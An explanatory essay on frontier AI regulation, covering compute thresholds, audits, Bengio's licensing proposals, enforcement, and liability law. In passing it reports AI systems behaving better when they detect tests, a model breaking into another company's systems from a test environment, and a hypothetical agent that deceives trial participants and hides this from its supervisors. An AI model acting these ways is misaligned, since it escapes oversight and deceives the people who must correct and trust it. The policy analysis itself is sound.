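In December 2026 a disclosure by Anthropic greatly weakened this reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and another user replied that the strongest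 Claude models may well have used more. A threshold of 10²⁶ might therefore still catch a company's best model while missing others nearly as capable.

Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models used. An official relying on public estimates would have believed that models were over the reporting threshold when they were not. Compulsory reporting would correct such errors for models above the threshold, but developers would not have to file anything for models below it. Officials would have to trust that a developer who had not reported a model had calculated its compute correctly.

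### Lower lines, moving lines and other triggers

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that the threshold should be lower. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss quite capable models and had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect his own company more than most, because he believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the proposal more credible, but at the sixfold rate, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

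Bengio had anticipated this in December 2023, when he wrote that regulators would have to adapt the threshold as AI became more efficient and safety better understood. Whether they should raise or lower it depends on the danger. Help with making a pathogen is as dangerous in 2026 as in 2023, so a threshold meant to catch it should fall as training becomes more efficient, and would cover ever smaller developers. Loss of control is mainly a worry about the most capable systems of the day, so a threshold meant for those could rise with the frontier. Bengio is worried about both dangers, and a single threshold cannot address both for long.

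A regulator could instead test what a model can do. This measures the danger more directly, but it can't be used to decide who must register before training, because there is no model to test yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Abilities can also increase after the test. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could adjust a model to fail a benchmark while keeping the ability. They compare this to the chipmaker Nvidia, which designed a slower chip that fell just below the American export limit.

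Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability that scores how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better methods as well as more computing. But it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit based on loss could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

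The most promising fix is to apply the registration requirement to companies. Any developer that spent more than a set amount on AI research, or used more than a set amount of compute in a year, would have to register all its significant models, however little each one cost to train. This would cover the Claude models Kaplan described. It would also count the compute used for experiments and for preparing training data, which a threshold for a single training run can leave out.

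The bookkeeping would be demanding. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed such a system to verify that companies had slowed their research. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips, and auditors would check the log. Dean and Larsen think a company could cheat the basic version, but that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. A registration threshold needs less precision, since a company at ten times the threshold is over it on any reasonable count.

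A company test would miss a small group that adapted another developer's open-weight model or found a much cheaper way to train its own. A law could therefore keep a compute threshold as well as the company test, and require anyone who met either one to register. Capability tests could then determine which registered models needed stricter treatment.

### What an auditor examines

Officials can check some filings against purchase records and electricity bills, but they need someone to examine the developer directly to verify claims about what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

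An auditor can examine the model by testing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards, or examine the company by checking whether staff follow its published safety procedures. Bengio wanted developers to keep records for auditors before training, before deployment and continuously afterwards.

Before training, there is no model to test, so the auditor can ask what abilities the developer expects, how it will protect the weights from theft, and which results would make it stop. Before release, the auditor can test the finished model and compare the results with the developer's own. After release, the auditor can review incidents, records of misuse and changes to the model. Guha and colleagues warn against a new audit for every update, because it would delay repairs as well as risky changes. A law could require a new audit only when an update adds substantial new abilities or removes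 a safeguard.

An audit's value depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. HireVue, which sells AI software for hiring, publicised a civil rights audit as proof that its product was fair. According to Guha and colleagues, the company had severely limited what the auditor examined, and outsiders could read the report only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, framed the questions its auditors would answer.

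Some frontier developers have given outside reviewers much more access. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also marks, where possible, the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, found during a three-week exercise with access to the company's code, internal documents and about a dozen of its staff. Outsiders who could only question a public chatbot could not have done that work.

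Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. But a company that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it, for example after an embarrassing report, which is when a legal right of access would protect the auditor most.

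### Who pays, and against what standard

In most industries the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who may then hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a client. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the factories they inspected. Other research they review finds that audits are less accurate when auditors sell other services to the same client or have a long relationship with it. The same problem will arise for the six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

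Government inspectors would avoid the conflict of interest, but there are too few of them. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates take government jobs. They consider an audit programme run entirely by a federal agency unrealistic, but they are considering a very wide range of AI systems. A government could probably audit a handful of frontier developers itself. It could also charge those developers a fee and use the money to pay private auditors it chooses.

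An independent auditor still needs a standard. Accounting has rules for how a company reports its finances and for how the auditor checks them, but frontier AI has no settled version of either. New York City required bias audits of hiring software without such standards, and had to postpone enforcement twice because so many people asked what the audit should contain. Standards can take decades to develop. American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but a standard that let different live scanners work together came only in 1993.

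Many frontier tests are still experimental, so a model may pass only because the test was too weak. Some recent models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. These problems are a serious objection to audits that consist only of tests, but less so to audits of the company, because a model's good behaviour in a test does not change the company's security arrangements or incident logs. Auditors can also study records of ordinary use, or retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, as Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science*.

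Clearer standards bring the opposite risk, that audits become box-ticking. An auditor with a fixed list can confirm that a company has a safety policy without checking whether the policy works. Some cybersecurity certificates mainly show that a company follows controls it chose itself. Guha and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because it can adapt as the technology changes, but for frontier models it would let the developer decide how much safety is enough.

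Leaving more to the auditor's judgement can make audits less consistent. Health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation, although training and peer review made them more consistent. A sensible compromise would be to fix a minimum set of tests and records, and give the auditor time and authority to look beyond it. Developers could also register their tests in advance, as sponsors of clinical trials do, which would make it harder to run many tests and report only the favourable results.

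Guha and colleagues suggest that AI auditors should themselves be audited. The United States did this for financial auditors by setting up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board sets standards for accounting firms and inspects samples of their work, and several studies have found that its inspections improved audits. In 2022 it examined more than 800 audits and expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of them. Financial auditing is much older than AI auditing and has far more settled rules, so a similar board for AI should expect to find deficiencies more often.

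## Licensing and the burden of proof

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it, but stopping its release requires legal power over the developer. Bengio would give that power to a licensing authority. He has never set out a complete scheme in one document, but his two 2023 Senate submissions and 2026 Security Council speech fit together well enough to describe one.

### Who would need permission, and for what

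The licences Bengio proposed in July 2023 would cover individuals as well as companies. Officials would track who worked with highly capable systems and whether they followed procedures for reducing risk. An engineer at a frontier company would therefore need a personal licence to handle the source code or weights. Someone who only sends questions to a chatbot presumably would not, though Bengio did not define what counts as "access".

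Under his December version, the developer would also need permission for each potentially catastrophic system, before "full training" and again before deployment. Bengio wanted scientific evidence that the system would be "sufficiently safe", and particular controls against systems that copy themselves or deceive people. Limiting the first requirement to "full" training matters because a developer needs small trial runs to produce that evidence. He did not say how safe a system had to be, how long officials could take or how a company could appeal.

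If officials refused a licence before training, the developer would have to abandon its plans and might lose some reserved chips. If they refused after training, the developer would have an expensive model it could not sell, and officials would have to decide whether it could keep the model for research. A developer that ignored a refusal would risk prosecution under the criminal law that Bengio wanted.

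American courts would probably hear challenges to such refusals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs, but does not rule out regulation. It also finds that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires fair procedure before officials take that interest away. A refusal before training is probably easier to defend, since no model exists yet.

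Bengio wanted one agency to run all this. He told the July hearing that legislators could not foresee every rule AI would need, and that a single agency could speak for the country abroad. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, warned that an AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of the many agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. An agency limited to frontier models would avoid much of that overlap.

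### Unsafe until shown safe

Bengio's central argument is that developers should bear the burden of proof. He argues that officials should treat a potentially dangerous system like a new drug, as unsafe until its developer proves otherwise, and should not have to find the problems themselves.

One reason is that the company has far more money and knowledge than a regulator. Stuart Russell told the same hearing that no agency could match the resources going into these systems. He had seen estimates of about $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing human-level AI, roughly ten times what the US National Science Foundation had for all the sciences it funds.

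Bengio also expected the rule to make companies pay for safety research. A company that has to prove its model is safe can't sell it until it fills the gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a finished model would earn $100 million a month. Safety research costing $50 million would pay for itself if it brought approval forward by one month. If the state had to prove danger instead, the same research might bring the company no legal benefit. It may even produce evidence against the company, while a rival that studied its own model less closely would have no such evidence to hand over.

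This incentive works only if a company believes officials might refuse a license. Even then, the company would pay for whatever evidence persuaded them, which might not be the evidence that best revealed the danger. Under Russell's recall rule, the threat came after release. A system that broke the rules would stay off the market until the company could show it would never break them again. This avoids the need for proof in advance, but it comes too late if the first violation is a catastrophe.

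In his July testimony, Bengio quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, it would not be allowed to take off. The comparison is persuasive about the danger, but it leaves out the harm that waiting could do. Grounding one plane only inconveniences its passengers, whereas withholding a model that could speed up medical research might lead to deaths. A licensing authority would have to weigh those deaths too.

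### The off-switch and open release

Officials will sometimes license a system that turns out to be dangerous. Bengio conceded in December that it might never be possible to guarantee safety perfectly, and he wanted the regulator's off-switch as a further layer of defence. He called it "one-way" without explaining the term. Presumably, the regulator could use it only to stop a system. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Dario Amodei also supported a way of recalling or shutting down systems, because he expected an unsafe one to pass testing at least once.

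Something close to this happened in 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A government can evidently get a hosted model switched off quickly when the developer cooperates. Bengio's switch is meant for a developer that refuses, which is harder to engineer because the developer controls the building and the machines.

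The episode also shows how imprecise a shutdown can be, because an order about some users ended the service for all of them. If hospitals or power companies depended on a model, switching it off could be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues recommend avoiding such uses unless there are strong protections against sudden withdrawal. A switch on the developer's servers also can't stop copies running elsewhere.

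Bengio wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether the company could publish a powerful model's weights. He pointed out that researchers had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 with little effort and a few hundred dollars. He told senators that only a tiny minority of open-source software was dangerous. He also saw a danger in keeping models closed, since one closed system far ahead of all others would give its owner enormous power. The regulator would have to balance the two dangers, and it could later reverse a decision to withhold the weights but could not undo their publication.

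### The fuller design of July 2023

Both of Bengio's Senate submissions linked to "Frontier AI Regulation", in which Anderljung and colleagues described licensing in more detail. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The licence could cover the company or the particular activity.

Their deployment licence resembles drug approval. To get and keep it, a developer would have to meet a set of safety standards. They thought this might not be enough, partly because companies use models internally and may never sell some of them. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run.

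The United States already regulates some work that is still at the research stage. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly them, even for testing. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. This programme is the closest match for Bengio's licences for individuals.

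What a developer could do with a finished model would depend on its assessed risk. The paper gives four levels.

| Assessment | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Release with no extra frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on passing the weights to risky parties |
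| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict germs that evade them | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks and banned uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft and possibly deletion |

The row on uncertainty differs from Bengio's rule. When tests are inconclusive, Anderljung and colleagues would let the developer go ahead and watch what happened, whereas Bengio would count the uncertainty against the developer. Most assessments of frontier models are inconclusive, so the two designs could treat the same model very differently.

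They also disagreed about timing. Bengio told the Senate he wanted action within months. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive, and wanted governments to develop standards, tests and expert staff first. They worried that premature rules would reflect a poor understanding of the technology, become hard to change, and burden safety research as well as other work.

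### Enforcement at home and abroad

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in June 2023 that governments could not enforce licensing. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they pointed out that malicious developers would not apply. Officials could look for them by making data centres report their largest customers, but would have to watch more and smaller customers as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019.

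Their main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers had used 384 chips for 60 days, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million. The chip time was

384 × 60 × 24 ≈ 553,000 hours

At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore relies on a cheap supplier or a bulk discount, but thousands of organisations could afford even the higher figure. They conclude that licensing only the most powerful models would "at most, buy a few years of time".

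Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), pointing out that the chips used to train models are the same as those in gaming computers, and that volunteers could connect thousands of them over the internet. Stopping these volunteers would require governments to monitor people's personal computers.

Falcon, however, was not a frontier model. Training one of those cost about $100 million at the time, according to Bengio's Senate testimony, and few organisations could do it. Those that can are mostly well-known companies with offices, investors and customers, which would find it hard to operate without a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that any given ability will eventually become too cheap to police. But a few years' delay could be very valuable if governments used it to prepare vaccines,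 repair vulnerable software and fund the countermeasures Bengio wanted; otherwise, licensing would only postpone the danger.

A national licence also does not bind foreign rivals, and might encourage companies to move abroad. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use. Developers want access to large markets, and moving abroad would not exempt them from the rules there. This approach would do little about a foreign laboratory that builds models only for its own government.

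Bengio proposed an international solution, including talks with China and trade barriers. In December he also suggested that countries outside an agreement might lose access to the AI supply chain. This threat could work while a few places dominate the production of advanced chips, but it would also give the excluded countries a reason to make their own chips. Until there is an international agreement, a country that licenses its own developers may slow them down relative to foreign competitors. It may also slow the competitors if the licence requires companies to protect their weights from theft.

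### Concentrated power

In his main argument, Howard assumes that AI will become as powerful as supporters of licensing fear. He wrote that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm. In his view, regulators could make it safe only by denying the public access to the model itself and allowing them only a restricted service. The staff of licensed companies would still have the full model, which would give them far more power than anyone else, perhaps including governments. Others would try to obtain the model through theft, bribery or blackmail, or by taking jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled it. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

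Kapoor and Narayanan described more ordinary harms from having few suppliers. If thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them. If the model scores a job applicant badly, every employer that uses it could reject that applicant. A few companies would also decide what millions of people can discuss with a chatbot.

Critics also suspected that the companies wanted licensing for their own benefit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. "Frontier AI Regulation" had contributors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An established company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a new competitor may not. This is a good reason to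 examine how a scheme would treat newcomers, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Bengio was a university professor when he called for licensing.

To address concerns about concentration, Bengio wanted many licence holders to have a duty to serve the public. He also wanted to spread his proposed non-profit laboratories across different democracies, so that if one lost control of its AI or came under an authoritarian government, the others could help defend against it. The laboratories' boards would include independent academics, civil society and representatives of other countries.

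This would weaken private companies' hold, but it would be expensive. Even LawZero's CAN$300 million might not pay for one leading system. The plan also does not limit the licensing board's power. Anderljung and colleagues recommended ordinary protections, such as a waiting period before officials can join the companies they regulated, rotation of staff, independent experts and subsidies for smaller applicants. They acknowledged that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse control over AI, and left open which checks would prevent it.

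The objection that licensing cannot be enforced partly conflicts with the objection that it would concentrate the market, because a licence that anyone can evade cannot give the licensed companies a monopoly. Both problems could still occur to some degree if honest small developers obeyed the law while criminals ignored it. A scheme that applied only near the frontier would exempt most small developers.

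### Openness and regulating use

Howard wanted wide access to powerful models. He argued that most people would use them to create and to protect, and that experts everywhere could find and counter threats that a few companies would miss. Open-source software supports this view, since outsiders often find and fix its faults. The comparison works less well for biology, because a software company can release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

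He also proposed regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Governments could require safety checks before anyone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and could secure machines that print DNA. These measures are good with or without licensing, and Bengio also asked for controls on biotechnology.

Howard stopped there because he thought a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one "cannot be a harmful activity". In summer 2026, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, which is strong evidence against this. If the test counts as a use, rules on use would have to apply inside the company during development, and Howard's distinction between development and use would largely disappear.

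### How large the danger is

Some critics think licensing responds to a danger that hardly exists. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun expects engineers to make advanced AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. According to Bengio's July testimony, LeCun shared Bengio's view that human-level AI could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades, so they mainly disagreed about whether people could control it.

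Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, likewise accept that AI systems pose risks but reject the idea that they are escaping human control. Bengio shares the worry about powerful people and sees it as a reason to put frontier AI under public authority, while Howard sees it as a reason against doing so.

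Kapoor and Narayanan's position has developed since 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study the subject. They call advanced AI transformative and want evidence about whether it could improve itself, but they expect that people and organisations will adapt slowly and that this will limit how fast AI changes society. They favour many defences, above all resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

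Such a portfolio could include a licence. But if change comes slowly, governments have more time to notice and respond to problems, so they have less reason to stop a model before training. The argument is convincing for AI's effects on jobs, schools or medicine, where organisations have to adopt the technology first. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker does not need the victim's organisation to adopt anything. Resilience is also the best protection when a licence fails, so the two policies complement each other better than the debate suggests.

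### A ban or a formality

A harmless model could still struggle to get a licence, because showing that something is harmless can be harder than showing that it is dangerous. A sceptic like LeCun may therefore have reason to fear licensing even if he is right that a model is harmless. Amodei told the Senate that if nobody could measure the risks, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". A strict authority would instead be unable to approve anything.

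Some simple statistics show the difficulty. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no dangerous failure. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail about once in 333 uses. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day could fail 100 times a day. These estimates also assume that the trials resemble real use, which is wrong if the model can recognise a test or attackers think of something that the testers did not.

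Engineers in other fields avoid this problem by understanding what they build. Russell told the senators that the nuclear industry's standard had tightened from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. Engineers calculate that rate from their knowledge of materials, designs and backup systems, since nobody could establish it by watching reactors. He said the corresponding understanding of AI was in its infancy.

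Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, see further difficulties in copying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines based on required experiments. They argue that officials would struggle to define the product they were approving, and that the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities. They conclude that copying drug approval without adapting it would work poorly for frontier AI.

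Bengio's phrase "sufficiently safe" does not demand certainty, which leaves an authority some room to grant licences. It could also grant limited permission, for example to a few vetted laboratories with no internet connection. It could start with conditions that inspectors can already check, such as protection of the weights and isolation during tests, and require more evidence about the model's behaviour as the science improves. Such a licence would prevent some thefts and escapes, but it could not establish that a very capable autonomous system was safe. For that kind of system, Bengio's rule amounts to a ban until someone finds a way to prove safety, and he seems willing to accept this.

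Amodei has since argued for starting with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. He warned that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that he also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which would leave little time for a gradual approach. Governments could meet both concerns by passing transparency rules and setting up the licensing authority at the same time, so that its staff gained experience before they had to refuse anyone a license.

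### What drugs and aircraft can teach

Drug regulation shows that a state can hold back a valuable product until its maker supplies evidence, without destroying the industry. Like Bengio's scheme, it has two stages. In the United States, a company must apply to the FDA before it first tests most new drugs on people, and must later show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. At the first stage, the company may generally begin testing after 30 days unless the agency objects. Bengio's rule for training is stricter, because a developer would need the regulator's explicit approval to begin.

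The comparison with drug approval is weaker on evidence. A drug trial tests one substance at known doses for a particular disease, and compares patients who took it with others who did not. A frontier model has countless uses, and customers can connect it to new tools after approval. The side effects of a drug trial fall on its patients, but a model being tested could also harm outsiders, for example by breaking into another company's computers.

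Both industries also learned much of what they know from disasters. Congress first required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. Investigators made flying safer by studying crashes. AI regulators could learn in the same way from thefts, frauds and failed containment if developers report them. But they could not rely on learning from accidents to prevent loss of control, because the first serious accident might be irreversible.

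Even an experienced authority can depend too much on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led an automated system to push their noses down. An AI licensing authority would face a wider gap in pay and expertise between its staff and the companies' staff than aviation regulators do, and would need enough testers of its own to check a developer's evidence and dispute it when it was wrong.

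## Liability for catastrophic harm

A licensing authority will sometimes approve a model that later causes great damage. In their joint paper of October 2023, Bengio and his co-authors wanted developers to be liable for such damage, but only for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented", as Mukherjee reported for Reuters. Some companies were already warning of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a co-author, said that sandwich shops had more regulations than AI companies and called it ridiculous to say that regulation stifles innovation.

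Under this wording, a court would ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and could have prevented it, which is close to the ordinary test for negligence. A developer that took every sensible precaution would owe nothing, and its victims would bear the loss.

The 2024 version in *Science* is stricter because it extends liability to harms that foreseeably follow from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. If an autonomous agent emptied a stranger's bank account in a way its developer never imagined, the developer could argue under the 2023 wording that it did not foresee the harm. The 2024 wording would still put it at fault for releasing a powerful agent it could not predict. Bengio and colleagues also asked governments to hold developers liable if their safety claims later prove false. Read literally, this would make a safety case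 something like a manufacturer's guarantee, because a victim would only have to show that the claim was wrong.

In October 2025, Bengio also said that a wave of lawsuits over AI agents could be "a good force" in getting developers to build safer systems, according to *Growth of AI agents may spur more complex litigation* (Swift, 2025).

### Negligence and strict liability

American judges and law teachers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A company should take a precaution when

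B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose better protection for a model's weights costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft that does $1 billion of damage from 1% to 0.2%. P × L is then 0.8% of $1 billion, or $8 million, which is more than B, so a developer that refused to spend the $5 million would be negligent.

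Under strict liability, the developer pays for the theft whether or not it bought the protection. It still has a reason to buy, since $5 million of protection saves $8 million in expected damages. Even with protection, a 0.2% risk remains, an expected loss of $2 million a year. The victims bear that loss under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability. If the model earns only $1 million a year after other costs, a developer facing strict liability will withdraw it. One facing negligence will keep selling it, although the model does more harm than good. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell judged the rules in a similar way, by weighing an activity's benefits against its costs.

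The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would extend an old rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities, uncommon ones that can do great harm even when everybody is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of keeping a pet tiger. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that negligence requires only well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still build a dangerous system. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better precautions.

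Ketan Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, gives a qualified defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that many of a model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer. A model that finds software faults, for example, also protects the customers of every company that fixes those faults. Suppose the model in the example above brings outsiders $3 million a year in benefits. Society would then gain $2 million a year from it, after subtracting the remaining risk, but strict liability would still lead the developer to withdraw the model.

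Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits, rather than let developers pass their risks on to other people. That would require officials to identify and price the benefits, which may be as hard as pricing the risks. A single liability rule may also not suit every case. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses and harms call for different rules, including negligence, strict liability and new legislation.

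### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence case, a victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. If a man poisons someone after getting advice from a chatbot, the victim's family would have to prove all of this to win a negligence suit against the chatbot's developer.

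This family could easily establish a duty of care, because everyone must take care not to cause foreseeable physical injury. Someone who had lost only money would find it harder. According to Ramakrishnan, the law recognises a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

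To prove breach, the family must name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult. In a summary of his paper, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he notes that current law does not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. A developer could therefore say that it did everything anyone knew how to do. The wording in *Science* seems meant to prevent this defence, but courts would have to change the law to apply that wording.

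Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic, because he thinks that when a model behaves outrageously, its victims will usually be able to find evidence of carelessness. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, which later agreed to settle. But searching a developer's files and hiring experts is expensive, so victims may accept a low settlement or never sue. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. He also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. This resembles the burden of proof Bengio wants in licensing, except that it would apply after the harm.

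The family also has to show that the chatbot's help made a difference. The poisoner may have used a library, or three chatbots from different companies. If he ran an open-weight model at home, the only record of his questions may be on his own computer. The family would have to show this even under strict liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that both kinds of liability assume a traceable chain of causes, which AI harms often lack. The European Union has revised its product liability law partly for this reason.

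A death is plainly a harm the law compensates. Weil thinks it cannot handle some others, such as damage to an election from disinformation.

Victims can also argue that a model is a defective product, which in some cases spares them from proving carelessness. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both strict product liability and negligence claims, a sensible precaution while the law is unsettled. A catastrophe could start with stolen weights, a free release or a model a company uses internally, and Ramakrishnan warns that product liability would not cover many harms from these sources even if courts accept that models are products.

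### When the developer cannot pay

Even a victim who can prove everything may be suing a company that cannot pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost is

0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion a year

If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It bears one-twentieth of the risk it creates, and its victims bear the rest. If a precaution costing $200 million a year would remove the danger, society should want the company to pay for it, but shareholders would be better off if it didn't.

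Some frontier developers are now worth much more than $50 billion, and one worth $500 billion would expect to pay half the cost. However, much of a company's value lies in its future sales, which a catastrophe would probably destroy before any victim could collect. Developers can pay large ordinary claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest ever, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). That is less than a six-hundredth of the loss in the example.

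Strict liability can make a judgment-proof company less careful than negligence would. Suppose a different precaution costs $30 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it would cut the developer's expected payments from $50 million to $25 million. That saving is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, the precaution could clear the developer of blame and save it the whole $50 million. The developer would then buy the precaution, which is worth $500 million a year to society. This works only if a court would notice that the precaution was missing.

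Compulsory insurance could make more money available for compensation. Neither rule would help after human extinction, nor would insurance, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate. Weil believes most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, ordinary damages would give developers little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

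### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. Courts sometimes award these damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Weil would apply them when a system causes a harm its developer can pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

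0.002 × $1,000 billion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. The developer would owe the punitive damages even though the disaster didn't happen, because nobody could have made it pay if the disaster had happened.

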